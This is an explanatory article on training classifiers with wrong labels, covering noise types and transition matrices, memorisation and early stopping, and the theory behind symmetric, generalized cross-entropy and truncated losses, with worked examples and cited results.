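# Training classifiers on wrong labels: truncated and robust losses, and how their gains are measured

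## What label noise is and how it is described

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, X-rays or sentences, into a fixed list of classes. Its makers collect examples, label each one with its class, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers agree with the labels. In almost any large dataset some of the labels are wrong, and researchers call these errors label noise. The term does not cover flaws in the inputs, such as a blurred photograph. By convention, the label in the dataset is called the noisy label, even when it is right, and the correct label is called the clean label.

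### From scores to a loss

A classifier first computes a score for each class, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Kim (2026), in *ML Refresher / Softmax Regression*, gives a three-class example in which scores of 1, −2 and 3 become probabilities of 0.118, 0.006 and 0.876. The classifier chooses the class with the highest probability, here the third.

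A loss is a number that measures how badly those probabilities fit the label. The standard loss is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of p, where p is the probability the model gives to the class named by the label. If the label names the third class, the loss is −ln 0.876, or 0.13. If it names the second class, the loss is −ln 0.0059, or 5.13. Engineers judge the trained model by its accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but they cannot train on accuracy directly, because a slight change in the probabilities usually changes no answer and so does not show the training procedure how to adjust the model.

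Gradient descent calculates how fast the loss would change as each of the classifier's adjustable numbers (its parameters) increased. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. It works through the dataset in small batches, and one full pass is called an epoch.

For softmax with cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the probability of the labeled class. Suppose the probabilities for three classes are (0.118, 0.006, 0.876). If the label is the third class, the gradient is (0.118, 0.006, −0.124). If an annotator recorded the second class by mistake, it is (0.118, −0.994, 0.876). Subtracting the gradient from the scores once raises the probability of the third class from 0.876 to 0.899 with the right label, but cuts it to 0.751 with the wrong one. The formula has no term for whether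 the label is correct. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* derives cross-entropy by making the observed labels as probable as possible, and those labels include the mistakes.

### Where wrong labels come from

Measuring the error rate of a set of labels requires more accurate labels to compare them with, and often there are none. Most published error rates are rates of disagreement between one judgment and a more careful one.

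Volunteers or low-paid workers often label large datasets. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) studied 187 annotators, nearly all of them school pupils, who graded disaster damage to buildings in aerial images after about seven minutes of instruction and 45 minutes of supervised practice. A committee later reviewed the buildings, and its final grade differed from the annotators' for 25.27% of the buildings in images from crewed aircraft and 36.95% of those in satellite images. The study had no ground inspections to compare with, so the true error rate could be higher or lower. Data processing also caused errors, because the image tiles cut many buildings into pieces, and where the pieces got different grades the processing step kept the most severe.

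Web scraping labels images using the text around them, without an annotator. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cordeiro and Carneiro, 2020) describes the Clothing1M dataset, which holds a million images from shopping sites with labels derived from the sellers' descriptions.

Most of the large public chest X-ray collections take their labels from software that reads the accompanying radiology reports. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) note that a report reflects the clinical context as well as the image. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two board-certified radiologists each reviewed 120 images from each of two such collections, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. Their disagreement rate is not a reliable estimate of the collections' error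 rate, because the sample was small, it gave six classes equal weight regardless of how common they are, and the disagreements were mostly about subtle conditions on which radiologists differ anyway.

Language models now write labels too. For *SynthAVE* (2026), Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon generated 12,726 product listings, each paired with a claim about an attribute such as colour and a label recording whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. They estimate that 90.5% of the generated labels were right. They then had 21 combinations of model and prompt vote on every label, and experts settled the 1,416 cases where the vote went against the generated label, which raised the estimate to 97.9%. Because the models tend to make the same mistakes, the team calculates that the 21 votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Khan and Misri (2026),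 in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, had the same problem at Intel. They kept a model-written example only if a second, blind pass chose the same answer, but a model from another family still disagreed with 3.5% of the labels in their held-out data. The figures are worse for harder material. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists reviewed labels that a language model had suggested for 1,000 chest X-rays. In 619 cases, most of the reviewers did not fully agree with the labels, though that count includes votes of "agree mostly".

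Some errors are built into the list of classes. In the lecture *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, Gala points out that some of the 1,000 classes in the photograph collection ImageNet overlap, such as "sofa" and "studio couch". If the task allows only one label, a photograph of a dog and a cat has no single right answer, however careful the annotator is.

Labels from experts can be noisy too. *CheXthought* (2026) measured agreement between readers of chest X-rays with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.92 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 0.23 for "pleural other", a catch-all category for findings that readers preferred to name individually. In *HistoBreastCAD*, two readers gave the same diagnosis for 66.32% of 95 images of breast tissue.

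### The noise rate and the kinds of noise

The noise rate, written η, is the share of labels that are wrong, so it depends on what counts as wrong. Gala cites a check of a skin-disease collection in which a dermatologist looked at 504 images, judged 3.4% of them wrongly labelled, and found that only 69.0% clearly showed the condition named. The noise rate is 3.4% if only the labels judged wrong are counted, and as much as 31% if every doubtful image is included.

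Two datasets with the same noise rate can differ a great deal in which labels are wrong. Uniform (or symmetric) noise replaces a label with any other class with equal probability. With ten classes and η = 0.4, a label stays correct with probability 0.6 and changes to each of the other nine classes with probability 0.4/9, about 0.044. Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025), in *Fault Lines*, give the example of a clerk who hits the wrong key. Noise rates may not be comparable across papers, because Cordeiro and Carneiro list a second variant in which the replacement comes from all the classes, including the correct one. With ten classes, a nominal 40% rate then produces only 36% wrong labels.

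In class-dependent noise, or asymmetric noise, the probability of each wrong label depends only on the true class. Experimenters simulate it by relabeling examples as a similar class. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, they relabel trucks as automobiles and deer as horses. Khan and Misri replaced each answer with the wrong option that models trained on the unaltered data gave the highest probability.

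With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a labeling error depends on the individual example. This is the most realistic kind of noise and the hardest to handle. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one. Jackson and colleagues suggest other cases, such as loan records that are less reliable the older they are, or clinicians who too readily assume that overweight patients have diabetes.

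Some papers, such as *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), still use older names for the same three kinds: noisy completely at random, noisy at random, and noisy not at random. The term "noisy at random" is easy to misread; it means class-dependent noise.

In open-set noise, an example's correct class is not one of the available labels, contrary to the assumption so far. Cordeiro and Carneiro give the hypothetical example of a CIFAR photograph that ends up in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the label 7. Web image searches return many images that fit none of the classes, and all of them get wrong labels unless annotators can answer "other".

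A few lines of code can produce uniform or class-dependent noise, so researchers often add errors on purpose to a dataset whose labels they trust. These errors are called injected noise, to distinguish them from human noise, the errors that annotators make.

### A transition matrix for three classes

A transition matrix T fully describes noise that depends only on the class. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i gets label j, so each row adds up to 1. The table shows an invented T for annotators who often mistake a fox for a dog. It also shows how many photographs each entry produces in a set of 1,000, with 500 of cats, 300 of dogs and 200 of foxes.

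| True class | Recorded as cat | Recorded as dog | Recorded as fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (500) | 0.90: 450 | 0.08: 40 | 0.02: 10 |
| Dog (300) | 0.15: 45 | 0.80: 240 | 0.05: 15 |
| Fox (200) | 0.05: 10 | 0.40: 80 | 0.55: 110 |
| All (1,000) | 505 | 360 | 135 |

The diagonal holds the correct labels, 450 + 240 + 110 = 800, so the noise rate is 20%. By true class, it is 10% for cats, 20% for dogs and 45% for foxes. The columns show how often each label is correct. Of the 360 photographs labelled "dog", only 240 show dogs, and 80 show foxes. Of the 135 labelled "fox", 110 (81%) show foxes, even though foxes are mislabelled most often. Papers report rates in both forms. Scarinci and colleagues report theirs by column. On a first count, 79.3% of the "contradicts the text" labels and 97.3% of the "supported by the text" labels were correct.

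Uniform noise with the same η puts 0.80 everywhere on the diagonal and 0.10 everywhere else. It also leaves 800 labels correct, but the wrong labels are spread evenly: 160 foxes keep the right label, 20 are labelled cat and 20 are labelled dog. Under the matrix in the table, 80 of the 90 wrong fox labels are "dog", so a classifier could learn from them that some foxes are dogs. Khan and Misri give this agreement among the wrong labels as the reason class-dependent noise is harder than uniform noise.

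The counts are averages. An injection program usually draws a random number for each label and changes the label if that number is below the noise level, so the count of foxes labelled "dog" would typically be within about seven of 80.

In both matrices, the largest entry in every row is on the diagonal, so the most common label for each class is the correct one. Real labels can break this pattern. For *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), labellers graded camera frames by how much cloud blocked the view. Frames labelled "cloudy" in the reference received 59% of their votes for "obscured" and only 21% for "cloudy". If the crowd was wrong, collecting more votes of the same kind would not correct the error. However, the reference labels came from a single annotator, so the crowd may have been right.

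*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) writes the general case of label noise as P(ỹ | x, y), the probability of the recorded label ỹ given both the input x and the true class y. T leaves out x. Suppose half of the 200 foxes are sharp pictures, which annotators record as fox, dog and cat with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and half are blurred, with probabilities 0.20, 0.72 and 0.08. These average to the fox row in the table, but T doesn't show that 72 of the 100 blurred foxes would be labeled "dog" and only 20 would be labeled "fox". T also has no row for open-set examples, because it covers only the listed classes.

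### Training, validation and test labels

Practitioners divide a dataset into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for choosing settings such as the step size or when to stop training, and a test set held back to measure the result. According to Gala, wrong labels in the training set change the model, those in the validation set change the settings, and those in the test set change what researchers can claim.

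Robust training methods deal with the first of these, but the others also occur in experiments. Khan and Misri corrupted only their training file and left the test labels unchanged. But their trainer sets aside part of that file to tune the model's confidence, so in every noisy run it used partly wrong labels for this step. Fytas and colleagues found that which X-ray models scored best depended on whether the test labels came from reports or from images.

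### The main responses

Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, sort the remedies for wrong training labels into four families. A robust loss replaces cross-entropy with a function that reduces the influence of wrong labels. A truncated loss, which belongs to this family, is constant once p falls below a threshold, so the example stops influencing training. Loss correction keeps cross-entropy but passes the model's probabilities through T before comparing them with the recorded label, so it depends on a good estimate of T. Changes to the training procedure include selecting examples, most often those with the smallest loss. Cordeiro and Carneiro note that this confuses difficult examples that have correct labels with mislabelled ones. Label correction tries to find and replace wrong labels, often with the help of a second model or a small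 set of clean examples.

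## How wrong labels damage a network during training

Nearly all recent research on label noise uses neural networks, which are classifiers that compute their scores through layers of simple operations. These networks often have more parameters than training examples, so they can fit wrong labels as well as right ones.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained several standard networks on them. One, Inception, reached 100% accuracy on the random labels but 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would score. On ImageNet, a larger version fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels. When they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with the share randomised. Researchers call fitting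 random labels memorisation, because the labels follow no general pattern and a network can only learn them case by case. Precautions such as weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and dropout (switching off random parts of the network at each training step) did not reliably prevent it.

Networks appear to learn simple patterns before they memorise, though. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points. With true labels, many images were classified correctly in every run and many others incorrectly in every run, which suggests that some images fit simple patterns that any run learns. With random labels, the images differed much less in how often they were classified correctly. They then randomised 20% to 80% of the labels and found that accuracy on held-out images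 peaked before accuracy on the training labels became high. Dropout slowed the fitting of random labels without reducing accuracy on real ones by much, so it may delay memorisation even though it cannot rule it out.

### The rise and fall of test accuracy

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, followed this process epoch by epoch. They trained a small network on MNIST for 200 epochs with uniform label noise, ten times at each noise rate.

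| Noise rate | Best test accuracy | Epoch of the best | Test accuracy at epoch 200 | Wrong labels fitted by epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | 98.5% | none to fit |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 85.5% | 98% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 65.9% | 98% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 43.0% | 97% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 20.0% | 96% |

At epoch 5, with 40% label noise, the network predicted the correct class for 95.7% of the mislabelled training images. It had fitted a tenth of the wrong labels by about epoch 12 and half by about epoch 20. Test accuracy had already peaked by then, so reporting the best epoch instead of the last can change a result by dozens of points.

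The final accuracy was close to the share of correct labels, at 43.0% when 40% of the labels were correct and 20.0% when 20% were. A classifier that labelled each new digit by copying the label of a similar training digit would score about the same.

The network was small and had no safeguards against memorisation, so these falls are probably larger than usual. But larger networks show the same pattern. In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), ResNet-18, a standard image network, eventually fitted nearly all the CIFAR-10 labels it was given at every noise rate, and its final accuracy on clean test images was lower when more of the labels were wrong.

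### Why correct labels win at first

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and tracked the correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. A network trained with cross-entropy first learned to predict the true class, even for many of the mislabelled images, but later switched to predicting their wrong labels.

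The gradient of cross-entropy explains the switch from learning the general pattern to fitting wrong labels. An untrained network gives all classes similar probabilities, so every example produces a gradient of about the same size, and the correct labels dominate because they agree with one another. Once the network has learned the general pattern, correctly labelled examples produce small gradients, and the wrong labels have most of the influence on training. With the probabilities (0.118, 0.006, 0.876) from the earlier three-class example, the gradient on the labelled class's logit has size 0.124 if the label is correct and 0.994 if the label wrongly names the second class.

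Liu and colleagues proved that the same sequence can occur without a deep network, in a linear classifier separating two clusters of points. Their proof applies when the spread of each cluster is small enough and each point has nearly as many coordinates as there are examples. Accuracy on the mislabelled points rises early in training, but if training continues without limit, the classifier fits every wrong label.

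Their remedy, early-learning regularisation, adds a term to cross-entropy that holds the network to its own early answers. For each example the method keeps a target t, a running average of the probabilities the network has given so far:

t(new) = β · t(old) + (1 − β) · p, with β between 0 and 1.

Here p is the whole list of predicted probabilities. The loss for one example is then

cross-entropy + λ · ln(1 − ⟨p, t⟩),

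where ⟨p, t⟩ multiplies the two lists class by class and adds up the products, and λ sets the strength of the term. The logarithm falls as the prediction comes to agree with the target, so training rewards agreement.

Suppose the target puts all its weight on the third class, the true one. The added term contributes −0.876λ to the gradient for that class. If the label wrongly names the second class, cross-entropy contributes +0.876, which would push down the true class's probability, but at λ = 1 the two contributions cancel exactly. If the label is right, cross-entropy contributes only −0.124, and at λ = 1 the added term brings the total to −1, so the example keeps influencing training long after its cross-entropy gradient alone would have faded. The wrong label still raises the second class's probability at first, but the added term opposes this more strongly as that probability grows.

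With 40% uniform label noise on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report 89.15% accuracy for their method and 81.88% for cross-entropy. With 80% noise, the figures are 73.86% and 53.82%. They copied the cross-entropy figures from an earlier paper, so differences in training set-up may explain some of the gap. The method also assumes that the network's early predictions are right. If the network learns the label errors early, the target preserves them.

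In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks trained on arithmetic tasks fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones, and a small network on MNIST did something similar. Both experiments used the whole dataset for every training step, which is unusual in practice. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on arithmetic followed the usual order and learned the correct answers first. By step 4,000 they correctly answered nearly all the sums that were mislabelled in the training data. They later memorised the wrong answers as well, yet still solved new sums almost perfectly, so memorisation does not always damage a model's answers to new questions.

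### When errors cancel and when they do not

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still reached 91% accuracy on MNIST. With ten random labels for every correct one, a larger network reached 85% on CIFAR-10. With five on ImageNet, the correct class was among the network's top five answers 70% of the time.

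If MNIST is given 100 random labels for each original label, every 101 labels for the same digit include, on average, 11 correct ones (the original and ten that are right by chance) and ten for each of the nine wrong classes. The random labels push the network equally towards every class, which flattens its probabilities but favours no particular mistake. The best fit to these labels gives the true class a probability of about 10.9% and each other class 9.9%. Confidence is very low, but the classifier is still right because it chooses the class with the highest probability.

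In a small batch, the gradients from random labels cancel only approximately. Of 128 examples, only one or two would come from the original correct set, so most of each training step is random. Larger batches and smaller steps helped. When Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch by averaging over all possible random labels, adding label noise no longer reduced accuracy.

The network needed more data when a larger share of the labels was random. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 with fifty. Including random labels, the training set grew from 22,000 examples to 510,000.

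Two features of the design make the results look better than those of most injection experiments. First, Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels without removing correct ones. The usual experiment replaces correct labels with wrong ones, so more noise also means fewer correct labels, and they found that losing correct labels does more harm than adding random ones. Second, they reused the same images many times with different labels, and no network can fit two labels for an identical image. However, they got essentially the same accuracy in a smaller check that used new images instead of repeats.

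A partial reproduction under the same title, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2024), found the same trends on MNIST but much lower accuracy. With fifty noisy labels for each clean one, most of its networks scored below 60%, compared with the high 80s in the original. Its author had to guess the network designs, and the code does not reset the networks between settings, so the gap is weak evidence against the original numbers.

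In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that under uniform noise a network can approach the best possible accuracy with no special treatment, provided the noise rate is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the rate must be below 90%. The proof covers networks whose estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grow without limit. The MNIST network in the table had 60,000 images and 200 epochs in which to memorise them, so its collapse does not contradict the proof.

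Systematic errors do not cancel, because they push the network in the same direction. Rolnick and colleagues tested this by making some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. But in their experiment, the chance of an error depended only on the class. A network can also distinguish sharp pictures from blurred ones, so the correct label has to be the most common for each kind of image that the network can tell apart. In the earlier fox example, the correct label was the most common for foxes overall but not for blurred foxes, so more photographs labelled in the same way would make the network more confident that blurred foxes are dogs.

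Baygorrea and Gomes found that a network learned systematic label errors almost immediately. They relabelled 40% of the images of each MNIST digit as the next digit up. After one epoch, the network predicted the assigned wrong label for 21.0% of the mislabelled images, against 0.8% under uniform noise at the same rate. It made the same mistake nearly as often on images of those digits in general, so it had learned a false rule and had not yet memorised individual images. Stopping early or trusting early predictions gives little protection against such errors.

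### Damage that accuracy hides

Accuracy measures only whether the top answer is right. Label noise also distorts the probability the network assigns to that answer, and the distortion changes direction during training.

With 40% uniform noise, cross-entropy trains a network to give the true class a probability of 0.6, because the label is correct that often. Around epoch 6, the MNIST network got about 96% of test images right but gave its top answer an average probability of only 0.61 on the training images, so it was far too unsure. By epoch 200 the problem had reversed. Even with 80% noise, the average entropy of its predictions on the training images was below 6% of the maximum, and it got only 20% of test images right. Baygorrea and Gomes give these confidence figures for training images, so overconfidence on new images is likely but inferred.

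Overall accuracy can also obscure differences between classes. Suppose a network memorised the labels in the earlier cat, dog and fox table and then made the annotators' mistakes at the same rates on new photographs. Its overall accuracy would be 80%, but it would recognise 90% of cats and only 55% of foxes. In the usual class-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, experimenters relabel images from some classes and leave the other classes untouched. Liu and colleagues list 80.11% accuracy for cross-entropy when 40% of the labels in the affected classes are wrong, close to the 81.88% under 40% uniform noise, but the class-dependent noise probably harms far fewer classes.

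### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means ending training near the peak of test accuracy, before the network has memorised many of the wrong labels. Engineers usually find the peak by watching accuracy on a validation set.

Under uniform noise this works even if the validation labels are noisy too. If a network's true accuracy is a, its expected accuracy against the noisy labels is

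(1 − η)a + (1 − a) · η/(K − 1).

With ten classes and a noise rate of η = 0.4, the best MNIST epoch, which has 96.5% accuracy on clean labels, would score 58.1% on held-out images with noisy labels. The last epoch, which has 65.9% accuracy on clean labels, would score 41.1%. The noisy scores are too low, but they rank the epochs correctly. However, the network cannot train on the held-out images.

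*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) presents Label Wave, a method for deciding when to stop training without validation data. After each epoch, it counts the training images whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch. The count falls while the network learns general patterns, rises when it starts to fit wrong labels, and falls again once it has memorised them. Correctly labelled images also contribute to the rise, as predictions for over half of them became unstable after the turning point. Label Wave smooths the count over several epochs, waits until several more epochs have passed without a new low, and keeps the network from the first low point.

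On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, Label Wave with cross-entropy reached 81.61%, compared with 80.29% when 5% of the data was held back for validation and 77.38% when 30% was. Much of that advantage comes from training on more images, and engineers could recover part of it by retraining on all the data for the number of epochs that validation suggested. Across many datasets and noise types, accuracy at the epoch Label Wave chose was less than one point below accuracy at the best epoch. In two settings, however, the table lists a higher accuracy for the chosen epoch than for the best one, which is impossible if both figures come from the same runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Baygorrea and Gomes wrote their own version and found it about as good as a noisy validation set for noise rates up to 40%.

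Yuan and colleagues say that the method does not apply when there is little or no noise, because test accuracy may then keep improving until training ends. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, suggest that large, deep image networks may not need early stopping even with a lot of noise. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 images, 1,400 of which were photographs of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the car labels. Large, deep networks fitted every car label, and their accuracy on cats and dogs barely fell. The result held under several training recipes and, in one type of network, with up to 80% random labels.

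The experiment was fairly mild because the test set contains no cars. Rolnick and colleagues had also found that randomly labelled images from outside the dataset's classes did only about half as much harm as mislabelled images from within them. When Boncoraglio and Zdeborová randomised the cat and dog labels instead, some of the deeper networks did get visibly worse late in training under one of the two recipes. Only about 10% of the training labels were wrong in that case, because half of the random labels were right by chance.

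They also worked out exactly when stopping helps in a simplified classifier with two parts. One part, of strength μ₁, learns the rule that the examples share, and the other, of strength μ⋆, fits individual examples. Early stopping helps only if

μ₁/μ⋆ > 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1),

where ε is the share of random labels. The threshold is 1.03 when 10% of labels are random and 0.44 when half are, so more classifiers benefit from stopping as the noise rises. A strong second part can absorb the random labels without disturbing the shared rule much. The authors do not know whether large networks avoid damage in the same way.

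Stopping training at a well-chosen point still leaves accuracy to gain, because the network has not finished learning from the correct labels. Yuan and colleagues used Label Wave to decide when to stop training with cross-entropy and with early-learning regularisation, on the same network with 40% uniform noise. Cross-entropy reached 81.61% accuracy and early-learning regularisation 90.45%, so early-learning regularisation does more than delay memorisation. Training with a robust loss still requires choosing when to stop. Hu and Ma trained networks with two existing robust losses on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and under several kinds of noise test accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off or fell.

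## What can be proved about noise-tolerant losses

An alternative to stopping cross-entropy training early is to replace cross-entropy with a loss that is minimized by the same classifier even when some labels are wrong. Certain losses provably have this property under certain kinds of noise.

The proofs concern the risk of a classifier f, its average loss over unlimited examples. The clean risk R(f) uses the correct labels, and the noisy risk R_η(f) uses the recorded ones. The minimiser of a risk is the classifier with the lowest risk among those the model can represent. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, call a learning method noise tolerant if the classifiers it learns from clean and from noisy data are equally accurate on clean data. This holds whenever one classifier minimises both risks.

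### The symmetry theorem

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that one property of the loss is enough under uniform noise. A loss L is symmetric if its values for all K possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the prediction:

L(1) + L(2) + … + L(K) = C.

Take an example whose true class is y. Under uniform noise its label is y with probability 1 − η and each of the other K − 1 classes with probability η/(K − 1). Its expected loss is therefore

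(1 − η) · L(y) + η/(K − 1) · (the sum of L over the other classes).

If the loss is symmetric, the sum over the other classes is C − L(y). Substituting this and collecting the terms in L(y) gives

(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · L(y) + ηC/(K − 1).

Averaging over all examples turns L(y) into the clean risk:

R_η(f) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · R(f) + ηC/(K − 1).

The last term is the same for every classifier. The factor in front of R(f) is positive when η is below (K − 1)/K, the same limit as in Priebe and colleagues' proof. Noise then shrinks the differences in risk between classifiers without changing their order, so the same classifier has the lowest risk with or without noise.

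With ten classes and η = 0.4, the factor multiplying the clean risk is 1 − 4/9, or 0.556. Mean absolute error is a symmetric loss with C = 18 for ten classes, so the last term is 0.8. Two classifiers with clean risks of 0.2 and 0.3 therefore have noisy risks of 0.911 and 0.967. At η = 0.9 the factor is zero and every classifier has the same noisy risk. Above η = 0.9 the factor is negative, and the classifier with the highest clean risk has the lowest noisy risk.

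Mean absolute error adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal answer, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. The total is 2 − 2p, where p is the probability of the labelled class. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the losses for all K possible labels add up to 2K − 2 for any prediction. For the earlier three-class prediction (0.118, 0.006, 0.876), the losses are 1.764, 1.988 and 0.248, which add up to 4, as they do for an even split of the probabilities. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its losses add up to 2.13 + 5.13 + 0.13 = 7.40 for that prediction but only 3.30 for the even split. The cross-entropy sum has no upper limit, while the sum for squared error varies only between 9 and 18 with ten classes.

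The proof makes no assumption about the data or about how flexible the classifier is.

### The older two-class results

*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014), an earlier paper by Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, gives the same condition for two classes. The 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, satisfies the condition, but gradient descent cannot minimize it. The hinge and exponential losses, which were standard before deep networks, do not satisfy the condition.

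Both of those losses are convex, meaning that their curves never bend downwards. This is convenient because a simple classifier trained on a convex loss cannot get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest. But a whole family of convex losses can fail under random label noise when used for boosting, a method that combines many weak rules into a weighted vote. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved in 2010 that for any such booster and any noise rate above zero, there is a simple dataset that the booster learns well without noise but classifies no better than guessing when trained with noise.

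In 2015, Brendan van Rooyen, Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson proposed the unhinged loss, which is both convex and symmetric. Let m be the classifier's score, counted as positive when it agrees with the label. The hinge loss is 1 − m when m is below 1 and zero otherwise, while the unhinged loss is 1 − m everywhere. Changing the label changes the sign of m, so the losses for the two labels are 1 − m and 1 + m, which always add up to 2. Long and Servedio's result does not cover the unhinged loss because this loss never levels off. Its disadvantage is that it has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by making the scores larger unless something limits their size.

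### When errors depend on the class

Ghosh and colleagues also proved theorems for two kinds of non-uniform noise, but these need more assumptions. If the noise rate varies between examples but the wrong labels stay evenly spread, a symmetric loss is noise tolerant provided the lowest clean risk is zero. If the lowest clean risk is ρ > 0, the noisy minimiser's clean risk is at most ρ divided by the factor for the highest noise rate, which gives 1.8ρ with ten classes and noise rates up to 40%.

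The proof for class-dependent noise again requires the lowest clean risk to be zero. In every row of the transition matrix, the correct label must also be more common than each wrong one, as it is in the earlier matrix for cats, dogs and foxes. The loss must stay between 0 and C/(K − 1), as mean absolute error does.

Zero clean risk means that some classifier can give the correct class a probability of 1 on every example, which rules out ambiguous pictures. Suppose a dim photograph shows a fox with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4, so the best answer is "fox". Under the matrix, the photograph gets the label "dog" with probability 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.56 and "fox" with probability only 0.35, so a classifier that minimises the noisy risk answers "dog". For any picture that could be a fox or a dog, this classifier answers "fox" only when the probability of a fox is above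 83%.

Olmin and Lindsten (2021) point out in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* that if noise changes which class is most probable for an input, no loss that trains a classifier to predict the most probable label can preserve accuracy. Loss correction with the exact noise transition matrix could recover the correct class.

### How close the Lq loss comes

Mean absolute error trains slowly and can end up with poor accuracy on harder datasets, because of its gradients. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, therefore proposed a compromise:

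Lq = (1 − p^q)/q, with q above 0 and at most 1.

At q = 1 this is 1 − p, half the mean absolute error. As q approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy. Below q = 1 the loss is not symmetric, but its sum over all labels stays between

(K − K^(1−q))/q and (K − 1)/q.

The sum is lowest when every class has the same probability and highest when one class has probability 1. The difference between these two values is (K^(1−q) − 1)/q, which shrinks to zero as q approaches 1.

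In the symmetry proof, the constant C now becomes a quantity that can vary by this gap. Noise can therefore put two classifiers in the wrong order, but only if their clean risks are close. The clean risk of the noisy minimiser exceeds the lowest possible clean risk by at most

η(K^(1−q) − 1) / (q(K − 1 − ηK)).

The table shows this for ten classes. The last column gives the loss of a classifier that assigns a probability of 10% to every class.

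| q | Gap in the sum | Largest excess risk, 40% noise | Largest excess risk, 80% noise | Loss of an uninformed guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.32 | 0.346 | 3.460 | 1.37 |
| 0.7 | 1.42 | 0.114 | 1.137 | 1.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.023 | 0.230 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

For q = 0.7, which Zhang and Sabuncu used in most of their experiments, the bound is informative at 40% noise. At 80% noise it allows an excess risk about as large as the loss of the uninformed guess, so it guarantees almost nothing.

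Zhang and Sabuncu also proposed a truncated version, which stays constant at (1 − k^q)/q whenever p is at or below a threshold k. With q = 0.7, k = 0.5 and ten classes, truncation cuts the gap from 1.42 to 0.55, and the same argument then limits the excess risk at 40% noise to 0.044. They state that any threshold of at least 0.3 narrows the gap for every q and any number of classes, but their own formula contradicts this. With ten classes and k = 0.5, truncation widens the gap once q is above about 0.84, and at q = 1 it removes the loss's symmetry.

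### Conditions weaker than symmetry

Symmetry is sufficient for noise tolerance but not necessary. Xiong Zhou and colleagues introduced a weaker condition, asymmetry, in 2021, and Hu and Ma build on it. Let w₁ to w_K be the probabilities that an input receives each label. A loss is asymmetric if the prediction that minimises w₁L(1) + … + w_K L(K) always gives the whole probability to the class with the largest weight. Despite the name, symmetric losses are a special case, and the term is unrelated to asymmetric noise. If every input has one correct class, which is also its most common label, the minimiser of an asymmetric loss is right on every input.

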